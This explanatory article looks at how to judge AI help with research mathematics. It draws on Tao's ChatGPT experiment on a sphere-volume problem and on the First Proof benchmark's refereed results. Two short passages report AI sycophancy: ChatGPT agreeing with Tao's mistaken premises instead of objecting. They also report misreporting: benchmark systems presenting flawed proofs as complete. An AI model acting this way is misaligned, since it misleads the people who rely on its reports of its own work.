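# Judging AI help with research mathematics: correct steps and good strategy

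## What does it mean to judge AI help at different scales?

Mathematicians use AI systems to look up known results, carry out calculations, write programs, draft proofs and suggest what to work on next. A system can be reliable at one of these jobs and poor at another, so anyone judging how well AI does mathematics has to specify the job. Help is hardest to judge on research-level problems, which arise in a mathematician's own work and have no answer in the published literature. The mathematician usually has no answer key and has to judge the help while the problem is still open. Even if every line of a calculation is correct, the proof it belongs to may rely on an approach that cannot work.

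### The parts of a proof

A research proof starts from a problem, a precise statement that someone wants to prove or disprove. The mathematician picks an approach, which is a general idea of why the statement should hold and which known tools might show it. The approach breaks the problem into lemmas, smaller statements on which the main proof relies. Each lemma has its own proof, made up of steps, and each step is one deduction or calculation that a reader can check without knowing the rest of the plan. A proof is locally correct when each step follows from what precedes it and from results that the author cites correctly.

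Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show all of this. The approach is to take any finite list of primes and find a prime that is missing from it. Let N be one more than the product of the primes on the list. The lemma is that N has a prime factor outside the list. The first step in proving it is that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The second is that no prime on the list divides N, because dividing N by any of them leaves remainder 1.

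Suppose a careless writer claims that N itself is always prime. This is false, since 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. But one line fixes the error, because the proof requires only a prime outside the list, and 59 is one.

A fatal gap can look much the same on the page. Suppose the goal is to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The writer multiplies a finite list of such primes together, multiplies the product by 4 and adds 1 to get N. The writer correctly notes that N also leaves remainder 1, then concludes that N must have a prime factor that does too. But if the list contains only 5, then N = 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. Rewording that line can't rescue the argument, because the construction doesn't guarantee a prime factor of the right kind. The theorem is true, but the proof needs a different N. Squaring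 twice the product and adding 1 works, because of a separate fact about the prime factors of numbers of the form x² + 1.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, drew this distinction well before language models could write research proofs. In a blog post on finding mistakes in papers, he separates local errors, which occur at a particular step, from global errors, which lie in the overall strategy. A referee can find local errors by reading line by line, but finding global errors requires broader questions, such as whether the same method would also prove something known to be false. Both writers above made a one-line mistake, and a reader needs to know what each line is for to tell which mistake is fatal.

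### Language models, harnesses and Lean

Klowden and Tao (2026) use "AI" for computer tools that perform increasingly complex cognitive tasks, from older hand-built programs to large language models. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, including proofs and computer code. In the simplest case, a mathematician types a question into a chat window, reads the answer, objects to it and asks again. Etingof (2026), in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for young mathematicians, expects this to take several rounds. He suggests giving a new proof to a second model, with a sceptical prompt, before reading it. He also warns that agreement between models is weak evidence, since they can share training data and make the same mistakes.

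Longer projects need a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, describe one in detail. They built it to study a number, still not known exactly, that measures how far an easy continuous version of a hard optimization problem can overshoot the true answer. Their harness has four parts:

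- a reasoning model, which does the mathematics in ordinary language and proposes experiments
- a coding agent, which writes and runs the programs that the reasoning model asks for
- session reports, which hold code, proofs and explanations for later sessions to read
- a "bulletin", a file through which the human operators steer the work without stopping it

The reasoning model starts each session by reading the reports and the bulletin and proposing a direction. The next few calls are for theory only, a rule the team added after noticing that the model took a short-sighted view of the project. In the remaining calls, twelve at most, the model may request computations. Up to five sessions ran at once. Over about 240 sessions in June and July 2026, the operators issued about forty directives, which are instructions that change what the system works on.

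Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and definitions. A person or a model first has to formalize the mathematics, which means rewriting it in a language that Lean can check. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Formal verification now works for very large results. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a Lean community post of 21 November 2026 on the verification of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of primes that had been open since 1859. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its users care about, and Andrew Sutherland, who wrote the part on formal verification in Etingof's guide, reminds them to make sure that it is.

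Lean also makes it easier to divide the work. Large formalization projects use a blueprint, a readable outline of the proof divided into lemmas. Tao remarked in a Mastodon post that contributors can then prove a lemma without fully understanding the global structure of the proof. *MathCoPilot* (2026) presents a similar AI system, where the mathematician points to a step in the blueprint and the AI breaks it down, proves it and formalizes it.

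### Three scales

This division of labour suggests three scales at which to judge help. The smallest is the single step, which is judged only on whether it follows. The next is strategy, the choice of approach to a given problem, including whether to prove or disprove the statement and when to give an approach up. The writer who multiplied by 4 and added 1 failed at strategy. The largest is understanding of the whole problem or project, which covers why a result is true, how it connects to the rest of the subject and what to do with it. Research judgement, which means deciding what a project should do next, including which results are worth having, belongs mostly at this scale. Tao used much the same three levels to sort his experience with a chatbot on a problem about spheres.

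Success at one scale does not carry over to the next. Tao points to an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which already contains dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for the proof, and some submitters have said they are not qualified to do so. Tao quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who measured success by whether mathematics "enables people to understand and think more clearly". A proof that nobody has understood achieves nothing by that measure, even if every step is correct.

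*Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between steps and strategy. The study tested three general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight proof problems from day-to-day statistical research. The problems came in four pairs, each with one case where the models were useful and one where they were unreliable. In three of the four useful cases, the models produced a correct and rigorous argument only after receiving a short strategy hint, a key reference or a clarifying instruction. So they could often work out the steps once someone had pointed them to an approach. The researchers picked the pairs to show a contrast, so the results don't show how often each outcome occurs, and stronger models have come out since.

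### Strategy as a separate skill

The idea that finding an approach is a separate skill is much older than AI. In *How to Solve It*, Pólya (1945) divided problem solving into four phases, which are understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying out the plan, and looking back at the solution. One of his examples is finding the diagonal x of a box with sides a, b and c. The plan is to spot a right triangle inside the box whose longest side is x and whose shorter sides are c and the diagonal y of the a-by-b face. Anyone who can do the algebra can then use Pythagoras's theorem to get x² = y² + c² and y² = a² + b², so x² = a² + b² + c².

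Carrying out a plan in research mathematics can take hundreds of pages, and people with the right plan can still fail, so execution deserves more credit than Pólya gave it. He called conceiving the plan the "main achievement" and carrying it out "much easier", mainly a matter of patience, which is fair for classroom geometry. He also warned that a student who accepts a plan on a teacher's authority may easily forget it while working through the details. The same could happen to a mathematician who takes a plan from a chatbot.

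People with a plan also do not always drop it when it fails. Schoenfeld (1992), in *Learning to Think Mathematically*, uses "monitoring and control" for the skill of tracking how the work is going and changing course in response. He had collected more than a hundred videotapes of college and high school students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60 percent of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose a direction and pursued it no matter what. One pair worked on a single approach for the full twenty minutes and afterwards could not say how it would have helped.

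Schoenfeld compares this with a mathematician who spent more than half his time making sense of a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician could readily recall fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students could. He also had plenty of bad ideas, but he abandoned them and solved the problem.

In his own course, Schoenfeld walked around the room asking students what they were doing, why they were doing it and how it helped them. By the end, fewer than 20 percent of attempts were headlong. The figures come from one teacher's classes and the expert is one person, so I would not rely on the percentages. But the contrast does show that good control can make up for missing facts. His questions also suit an AI's suggestions rather well, because asking what a step does tests the step and asking how it helps tests the strategy.

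Someone can also know a method but not think to use it. Mason and Spence (1998), in *Towards a psychology of knowing-to*, argued that teachers can know facts, techniques and reasons but fail to act on them during a lesson because they lack "knowing-to", the knowledge that comes to mind at the moment it is needed. Similarly, a student may understand proof by contradiction and use it whenever an exercise asks for it, but never think of it when starting a proof without a prompt. Mason and Spence identify the problem from descriptions, including a close study of one teacher's algebra lessons, but do not measure how common it is. Li and colleagues apply the idea to AI. Their system could often rethink its approach when the operators told it to, but it did not reliably do so unprompted when it should have.

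### Correct, helpful, or the best thing to try

People often confuse three questions about AI output: whether it is correct, whether it helped the person who asked, and whether it was the best thing to try. A referee can determine correctness from the text alone, without knowing who asked or why.

How much AI helps depends on the person using it. Etingof describes how a mathematician weighs the usefulness of each possible next step against its difficulty, and often decides that an illuminating example is too much work. AI can reduce the work enough to make the example worth doing. Even a wrong proof may help if it contains a good idea and the reader quickly sees the mistake. But correct output can be useless to the person who gets it. Etingof compares a student who has AI do the exercises to a marathon runner who trains on a motorcycle. Pólya had a similar complaint about teachers who ask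 a student working on the box problem whether they could apply Pythagoras's theorem. A student far from the solution will not see the point of the question, and one who does see it has very little left to do.

How much time AI saves or wastes also depends on who is using it. Etingof warns young mathematicians about getting stuck in arguments that look smooth but contain bugs. In OpenAI's profile *Terence Tao* (2026), Tao says that AI now saves more time than it wastes. That is good evidence about Tao, but he can recognise a bad argument faster than most people, and a graduate student might lose a week on the same answers. OpenAI also sells the product in question.

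To decide whether something was the best thing to try, a judge has to compare it with approaches that nobody took. This is the hardest of the three questions, and a finished proof contains little of the evidence needed to answer it. Sun and colleagues want human experts to watch for results that are mathematically valid but scientifically weak, and for proofs in which the target has changed without acknowledgement. In the example with primes, the claim that four times the product plus 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is correct, so Lean would accept it, but it leads to a dead end.

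### Why the boundary moves

None of these scales has a fixed size. Suppose the director of a larger project needs to know that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4. The director may see this as one lemma on a list, but for the person assigned to prove it, it is a whole problem with a strategy to find, such as squaring twice the product of any finite list of these primes and adding 1. That strategy needs its own lemma, that every odd prime factor of x² + 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and proving that lemma also takes an idea.

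Li and colleagues define their terms with this nesting. A researcher starts from the research state, which is the working record of goals, proved and conjectured claims, failed approaches and caveats. Research judgement means using that record to choose a high-level action, such as proving a lemma, testing a construction or searching for a counterexample. Technical execution means planning and carrying out the steps that the action requires. Execution in this sense therefore includes much of what Pólya would have called devising a plan.

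Scale matters when comparing studies. Sun and colleagues found that models execute a strategy better than they choose one, and Li and colleagues found that their system executed better than it judged what to do next. These findings concern choices at different scales. The models in the statistics study often failed to find an approach to one stated problem. The Grothendieck system, which used newer models and a harness, usually found an approach but had trouble running the project as a whole.

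The boundary between steps and strategy also shifts over time. After testing an OpenAI model in September 2024, Tao compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026, according to OpenAI, he was using ChatGPT regularly in his research, including for code. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a broader move from specialized tools towards systems that can tackle difficult open problems with much less human direction. Once a mathematician can hand over a whole problem in one instruction, choices that used to count as strategy become part of carrying out the task. Anyone who claims that AI is good at steps and bad at strategy therefore needs to state the size of the task and name the model.

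## What did Terence Tao's experiment at three scales show?

In October 2025, Tao used ChatGPT (GPT-5 Pro, now several generations old) on an open geometry problem outside his own field, then judged its help at three scales. Other mathematicians solved the problem later that month, so readers can compare the help Tao got with the answer.

### The problem

The problem comes from the geometers Dmitri Burago and Anton Petrunin. Petrunin posted it in 2022 on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, under the title "Sphere with bounded curvature". The question is whether a sphere that never bends more sharply than the unit sphere must enclose at least as much volume as the unit sphere, 4π/3 (about 4.19).

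"Sphere" here means any closed surface that can be deformed into a round sphere. It may have dents and folds, but it can't have a handle, as the surface of a doughnut does. A slice through a point, at right angles to the surface, gives a curve. The size of its curvature at that point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. The largest and smallest curvatures found as the slice turns around the point are the principal curvatures. On the unit sphere both equal 1 everywhere. The problem requires both to stay between −1 and 1, where a negative value means the surface bends inwards, as it does at the bottom of a dent.

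The answer is yes for curves in the plane. German Pestov and Vladimir Ionin proved in 1959 that a closed curve that does not cross itself, and never bends more sharply than the unit circle, must contain a whole unit disc. The same statement about balls in space is false. Bolan (2025), in *Genus zero surfaces with volume and principal curvature less than a unit sphere*, recounts that Vladimir Lagunov and Abram Fet found spheres in the 1960s that obey the curvature bound but cannot hold a ball of radius much above 0.22. Those spheres still enclosed more volume than the unit ball, so the question about volume stayed open.

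There was also evidence for a negative answer. Petrunin had found a surface with two handles, now called Petrunin's fishbowl, that satisfies the curvature bound and encloses a volume of only about 3.30. Rostislav Matveev improved the design and reduced the volume to about 1.44. The curvature bound alone therefore doesn't guarantee a large volume, and any proof for spheres must use the fact that they have no handles. Tao's old test for global errors is to check whether the same method would also prove something false. An argument for spheres that works equally well for the fishbowl fails this test, so it must be wrong.

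A partial result had been public since July 2025. Qiu (2025) proved in *On the curvature bounded sphere problem in R3* that a sphere obeying the bound must contain a unit ball if the whole surface fits inside an open ball of radius 2.

### Surfaces that are almost round

Tao began with surfaces close to the unit sphere, according to Data Party THU's *What Happens When a Fields Medalist Teams Up with ChatGPT‑5?*, a secondhand account of his posts. This is a natural starting point for an analyst because small changes to a round sphere lead to equations that analysts know how to handle.

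A short calculation shows why the conjecture looked plausible there. The surface lies at distance 1 + u from the origin, where u is a small number that varies with direction. Its mean curvature H, the average of the two principal curvatures, is approximately 1 − u − ½Δu, where Δu is the Laplacian of u, which compares u at each point with its average nearby. Both principal curvatures are at most 1, so H is too, and u + ½Δu must be at least zero up to small errors. The Laplacian averages to zero over the whole sphere, so the average of u can't be negative. The change in volume is, to the same accuracy, the total of u over the sphere, so small deformations that respect the curvature bound do not reduce the volume to first order.

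A full proof must also control the terms that this approximation leaves out. Data Party THU reports that the model made a small algebraic slip in estimating one of them. Such slips are usually harmless. Klowden and Tao (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that a single wrong sign can invalidate a long argument, but that a reader can more often repair the error if the proof has a clear strategy for its main difficulties. The larger risk here was that a sound proof for almost round surfaces would make the general statement look more likely than it was.

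### The proof for star-shaped surfaces

The work with ChatGPT led to a proof for a much larger class, the star-shaped surfaces. A surface is star-shaped if some point inside it can be joined to every point of the surface by a straight line that stays inside. Convex surfaces are star-shaped, and so is a rounded starfish, but a deep bowl with a narrow neck is not.

Let the origin be that special point. At each point x of the surface, let ν be the unit vector pointing straight out of the surface. The support function s is the dot product of x and ν. It is the distance from the origin to the plane that touches the surface at x, with a minus sign if ν points towards the origin's side of that plane. For a star-shaped surface, s is never negative.

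A is the area of the surface and V is the volume it encloses. The proof needs three facts, and scaling explains two of them. Enlarging the surface by a factor of 1 + t, where t is tiny, moves a point x outwards by ts.

1. **∫s = 3V.** The enlargement adds a layer of volume t∫s. But multiplying all lengths by 1 + t multiplies the volume by (1 + t)³, which adds about 3tV. The two must agree.
2. **∫Hs = A.** A small patch that moves outwards by a distance d grows by a fraction 2Hd of its area, so the total area grows by 2t∫Hs. Scaling multiplies the area by (1 + t)², which adds about 2tA. This is Minkowski's formula.
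3. **A ≥ 4π.** Willmore's inequality states that ∫H² is at least 4π for every closed surface. Here H lies between −1 and 1, so H² is at most 1 and ∫H² is at most A.

The curvature bound now gives one more inequality. Since H is at most 1 and s is not negative, Hs is at most s at every point. Putting everything together gives

4π ≤ A = ∫Hs ≤ ∫s = 3V,

so V is at least 4π/3. For the unit sphere, H and s both equal 1 everywhere and every inequality becomes an equality.

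The argument is four lines long and each line is easy to check. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem could replace Willmore's inequality, because it makes the total of the product of the principal curvatures equal to 4π on any sphere, and that product is at most 1. A mathematician who specialised in surfaces would probably have found the proof easily. For someone from another field, the hard part is knowing that Minkowski's formula exists and that it fits the problem.

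It is less clear how much of the result was new. Bolan calls it "another proof" and reads Qiu's earlier paper as already covering star-shaped bodies. *Supersqueezed sphere* (Qiu, 2025) instead credits the star-shaped case to Tao "in collaboration with AI". The two theorems overlap but differ. Qiu's July result produces a unit ball inside the surface, but only for surfaces that fit inside a ball of radius 2. Tao's gives only the volume, though it covers star-shaped surfaces of any size. Data Party THU also points to earlier work by Konstantin Pankrashkin. The doubt about novelty doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it makes the proof weaker evidence that ChatGPT can find new mathematics.

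### Where the proof breaks

The step from ∫Hs to ∫s depends on s never being negative. Multiplying the inequality H ≤ 1 by a positive number preserves it, while multiplying by a negative number reverses it. Wherever s is negative, Hs is at least s, so those parts of the surface push the inequality the wrong way. Subtracting Minkowski's formula from the volume formula shows exactly what is at stake:

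3V = A + ∫(1 − H)s.

The factor 1 − H is never negative, so the last integral cannot reduce the volume on a star-shaped surface. On other surfaces the integral can reduce the volume, and a surface with a large area can enclose very little volume.

A thin spherical shell, the region between two concentric spheres of radius 2 and 2.05, shows how large the effect can be. Its principal curvatures are at most ½ in size, well within the bound. Its total area is about 103, so if the star-shaped argument applied, its volume would be at least 34. The actual volume is about 2.6, much less than that of the unit ball. On the inner sphere, the direction out of the region points towards the centre, so s is −2 while Hs is +1.

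The shell isn't a counterexample, because its boundary consists of two separate spheres. Cutting a hole in the shell joins them into one surface, the boundary of a thin bowl, which is topologically a sphere. But the curvature bound doesn't allow the bowl to have a sharp rim. The surface has to turn around the rim in an arc of radius at least 1, so the rim is at least 2 units thick and takes up a lot of volume. Rounding the rim doesn't produce a counterexample if the bowl is rotationally symmetric. Qiu notes that, by the theorem of Pestov and Ionin, any such surface of revolution must enclose a unit ball.

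The curvature bound allows two sheets of the surface to run side by side with almost no space between them. It matters only where the sheets have to turn or meet, so the difficulty is connecting thin pieces efficiently. Calculations near the round sphere never reach that situation.

### Tao's verdict at each scale

Tao described the experiment in a thread on Mastodon, a social network. He found ChatGPT useful at the smallest scale, individual calculations. At the middle scale, strategy, it offered little help and sometimes agreed with him when it should have objected. At the largest scale, the exchange helped him see where the difficulty of the problem lay.

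The star-shaped proof supports the first of these judgements, since other mathematicians have used it and anyone can check it in a few minutes. Because it combines standard facts, it also shows the kind of calculation where a well-read assistant helps a newcomer most. ChatGPT contributed a little more than single steps, because choosing Minkowski's formula is a small piece of strategy. As with the prime numbers in the previous section, the boundary between steps and strategy depends on the size of the task. The strategy was good for the star-shaped case alone, but that case was one possible route into the original problem, and the route ended before the hard part.

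There is less evidence on strategy, and it comes mainly from Tao's own account. Data Party THU adds that the model failed to challenge a false assumption Tao had made about the inner radius of the surface. That detail needs some caution, because the same page reduces the star-shaped proof to an argument that would make every surface in question a round sphere, which is plainly false. But the general complaint is plausible, since AI advice often goes along with a user's mistaken premise.

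ChatGPT was more useful on another MathOverflow problem, where Tao already had a theoretical analysis and needed concrete numbers. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT wrote Python code, spotted errors and helped choose parameters, saving him hours of manual work. Tao had settled the approach to this problem before asking for help, but with the spheres he still needed to find out whether the statement was true, and he could not do that with accurate calculations on the wrong class of surfaces.

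Outside evidence gives some support for the benefit at the largest scale. Tao posted an answer to Petrunin's question, and Bolan cites the version from 15 October. It contained the star-shaped proof, a proof that the volume can't be arbitrarily small, and a discussion of what a counterexample might look like. Bolan, who later built a counterexample, calls that discussion useful. The lower bound on volume was less of an advance, because it also follows from the work of Lagunov and Fet. Their ball of radius 0.22 has a volume of about 0.05, roughly a ninetieth of what the conjecture required. It is also hard to tell how much of the insight came from ChatGPT and how much from Tao, who would have learned something from working on the problem for a few days with any assistant that could do the algebra.

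By March 2026, Tao was using AI regularly in his research, and OpenAI (2026) reported that he expected easier routine problem-solving to make other skills scarce, including choosing the right problem and checking the result. This is consistent with what happened with the spheres.

### The counterexample

The answer to Petrunin's question is no. On 17 October, two days after the date on Tao's answer, Matthew Bolan posted a comment linking to a three-dimensional model of a sphere that obeys the curvature bound and encloses less volume than the unit ball. He corrected one of its surfaces on 20 October and posted a fuller explanation on the 24th. Hongda Qiu also posted a counterexample that day and, after some corrections, published it in November as *Supersqueezed sphere*. The parts that contain the volume appear identical in the two constructions.

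Both start from the fishbowl. Its walls are thin double sheets that can hold arbitrarily little volume. Almost all the volume sits in a ring where three walls meet, because the curvature bound prevents the surface from closing the gap between them. In cross-section, the gap is the three-pointed region between three unit circles that touch one another, with area √3 − π/2, or about 0.16. Rotating this region around an axis about 1.42 from its centre of mass produces the ring. Its volume is the area times the distance the centre of mass travels, or 2π × 1.42 × 0.16 ≈ 1.44.

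The fishbowl has two handles, so it is not yet a sphere. A handle can be removed by cutting the surface around it and covering each of the two cut ends with a disc, so removing both handles takes four discs. The appendix to a revised version of Qiu's earlier paper (2026) suggests this, in the hope that the discs would not add too much volume. In the finished surface, each pair of discs forms the two sides of a plug, which Bolan and Qiu call a cork. The cork has a thin membrane in the middle, and its volume lies around the edges.

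Bolan plugged one handle easily, and the resulting surface, which had a single handle, already beat the unit ball. The second handle was harder to plug because there was no convenient place for another cork. He squeezed the bottom of the fishbowl to create an opening that matched the first, so a mirror image of the same cork would fit. A computer algebra script then confirmed that the pieces join smoothly enough, obey the curvature bound and form a single sphere.

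Qiu calls his version a jerrycan and divides its volume into five pieces of three kinds:

| Piece | Number | Exact volume of each | Approximate value | Qiu's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half of a cork, a | 2 | π(2 − 2/√3)(√3 − π/2) | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Lower half of a cork, b | 2 | 8 − 2√3 + π√3 + π²/3 − 4π | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Central piece with its tube, c | 1 | 4π√3 − 2π − 2π² + π²/√3 | 1.44 | 1.5 |

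The total is 2a + 2b + c. Qiu's rounded bounds put it below 1 + 1.6 + 1.5 = 4.1, which settles the question because the unit ball has volume 4.19. The exact formulas give about 3.70, about 12 percent less than the unit ball's volume. These figures describe the limit in which the thin walls have no thickness. A real example needs slightly thicker walls and some smoothing at the joins, but both changes can be made small enough to keep the volume well below 4.19. Neither Bolan nor Qiu claims to have found the smallest possible volume.

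Studying almost round surfaces could not have led to this shape, because a counterexample had to be big, folded and mostly thin. Qiu's July theorem rules out a counterexample inside any open ball of radius 2, and a ball that size has room for deformations far larger than the ones Tao first considered. The proof for star-shaped surfaces also rules out many larger surfaces.

### Judging the advice afterwards

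Because the inequality is false, every plan for proving it in full would fail, however accurate the calculations. If ChatGPT encouraged Tao to expect the argument for nearly round surfaces to extend to all surfaces, it was wrong. A good adviser would have asked early whether the statement might be false. The fishbowl, which was described in the literature on the problem, gave a specific reason to ask, since it showed that thin walls could make the inequality fail once handles were allowed.

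Starting near the round sphere was less clearly a bad decision. Mathematicians often try the easy cases of a conjecture first, and these cases produced true theorems that narrowed the search. Qiu's paper described both a possible route to a proof, by treating surfaces inside some large ball separately from the rest, and the idea of modifying the fishbowl, so someone who knew the problem well was keeping both possibilities open. The failure at the strategic scale was more likely staying too long with the attempt to prove the statement and giving too little weight to the evidence against it.

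We also can't tell from the counterexample what ChatGPT would have done with a different question. Tao is an analyst and began with the regime that suited his training. If he had asked for ways to close up the fishbowl's handles, he might have got useful suggestions, or a confident description of a surface that broke the curvature bound. Qiu remarks that the volume calculations "require patience, but almost no ingenuity", which suggests ChatGPT could have helped with them once someone had proposed the surface. The proposal came out of years of work on fishbowls by Petrunin, Matveev and others, and Bolan does not credit AI with any part of it.

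A different model or mathematician might also have produced a different division between the scales. Tao later described claims about AI capability as a family of conjectures with many free parameters, and this experiment tested one setting of those parameters. But it is a concrete example of AI giving real help with a correct proof that covered only surfaces on which the mathematical conjecture was true.

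## What do expert referees find in AI-written proofs?

Tao's account of the sphere problem is one mathematician's judgement of one chatbot, on a question that nobody had yet answered. First Proof, a project that a group of research mathematicians started in early 2026, is a more controlled test. The organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so a proof exists and no AI system can have read it. In June and October they also had specialists referee the AI-written proofs, much as a journal would. When Tao discussed what AI can do in August 2026, the only results he mentioned were First Proof's.

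### February: an open trial

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published a first batch of ten questions from their own research. They had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each question, and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February. Anyone could try the questions with any system. The organisers asked for full transcripts, but did not enforce rules or grade the answers. In the organisers' own trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think got one attempt at each question and struggled with many of them.

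Harvard FAS, the university's arts and sciences faculty, reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. That count is uncertain because the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work a mathematician had done by guiding the system. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos listed two problems as "AI-solved" while still auditing the proofs. They also advised people not to stop at one prompt, which is sensible for a mathematician who wants an answer but makes the result much harder to score.

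### June: thirty-nine solutions

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves for the second batch, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians in ten fields each contributed a problem with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They also wrote down in advance the main idea of their proof and how hard it had been to find. In April the contributors tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the ten that went into the test.

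Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers sent the same prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses from academic teams. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zürich and Aarhus, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tao is one of the UCLA project's principal investigators. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt and no human input.

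Thirty specialists met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to read the results. Two or three of them refereed each solution, which carried an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger in place of the system's. The editors then settled on one of four verdicts:

- essentially flawless, where any remaining disagreements are about style
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, for a flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to fix
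- reject, for a strategy that is not clearly salvageable

A proof passed if its verdict was minor revisions or better. When referees hesitated between minor and major revisions, the editors asked them whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone checking the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

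| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | no solution | flawless | flawless | reject |
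| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Matroids | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
| Passes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of model calls | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, five of them as essentially flawless, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. The best system passed six. ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers repeatedly returned errors. The organisers think it plausible that the system would have passed, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. This probably explains why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, put the best score at "six or seven". The Momus team reported timeouts that corrupted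 parts of its run, so its single pass may also understate what the system can do.

Extra computing helped less than one might expect. The UCLA harness cost about forty times as much as ChatGPT and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed six, including four of those five as well as Problems 3 and 5.

### October: marks below zero

In June, a confident wrong answer, an honest partial one and a blank page all counted as fails, so a system had nothing to lose by submitting a bad proof. The prompt that OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT even included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". In some failed solutions the systems admitted the gaps, but in others they presented the proof as complete. The second kind takes a mathematician more work, because they have to find the gap before deciding whether anything is worth saving.

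First Proof (2026) therefore introduced negative marks in the third batch, to give systems a reason to submit nothing when they had no correct answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that referees score correctness from −1 to 1, and that an average of 0.5 or more counts as a pass. Suppose, to simplify, that a right proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no submission 0. The expected score for a proof that is right with probability p is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A system should therefore submit a proof only if it is more likely right than wrong, and it can benefit from the rule only if it can judge its own proofs.

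The organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, again giving each one 24 hours and no human input. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains.

| System | Main models | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
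| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, queried directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. ProofCouncil missed only the one about geodesic boundaries, which GPT-6 Astra passed on its own with a score of 0.67. MerLean could use the same model but passed three fewer problems than the model alone. A harness can evidently make a model perform worse, so a system's failure does not always reflect the limits of the model inside it. Humanize was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

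Siege left some problems unanswered, so its three passes came from fewer than ten attempts. In the headline count, Siege gets no credit for leaving a problem blank, because a blank and a score of −1 both count as not passed. Readers deciding how far to trust a system's proofs also need the average scores or the share of submitted proofs that were right.

Separate marks for citations and exposition also show weaknesses that a passing grade does not. Reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but about a third received negative average scores for exposition.

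Anthropic and OpenAI, which had systems in the October test, have also given First Proof unrestricted donations. The organisers publish the solutions, referee reports and system logs, so other mathematicians can check whether the verdicts were fair.

### Why the batches cannot be pooled

The totals for the three batches are not directly comparable, because each batch measured something different. At least six problems were solved by somebody in February, seven in June and ten in October. In February the participants ran their own systems, sometimes with a mathematician's help, and OpenAI used an internal model. The June and October tests admitted only publicly available models and allowed no help. The February total comes from informal discussion, the June total from editors' verdicts and the October total from averaged scores.

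The problems changed too. The maximum length of the human proof rose from about five pages to eight and then twelve. Because of the April screening, the June set contained only problems that several good models had just failed to solve in half an hour. A benchmark whose problems are chosen this way gets harder as models improve, so models could make a lot of progress while scores stay flat.

Comparisons within a batch are safer, since every system had the same problems and referees. First Proof makes one comparison across batches, reporting that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly in October than in June. This matches the verdicts for OpenAI's model, which solved five in June and seven in October. For ProofCouncil it implies seven in June, but the verdicts show six, so the claim holds only if Problem 6 counts as solved. The improvement is probably real,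 particularly as the cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI. But with only ten problems in a batch, a single problem on an unlucky topic changes a score by ten percentage points.

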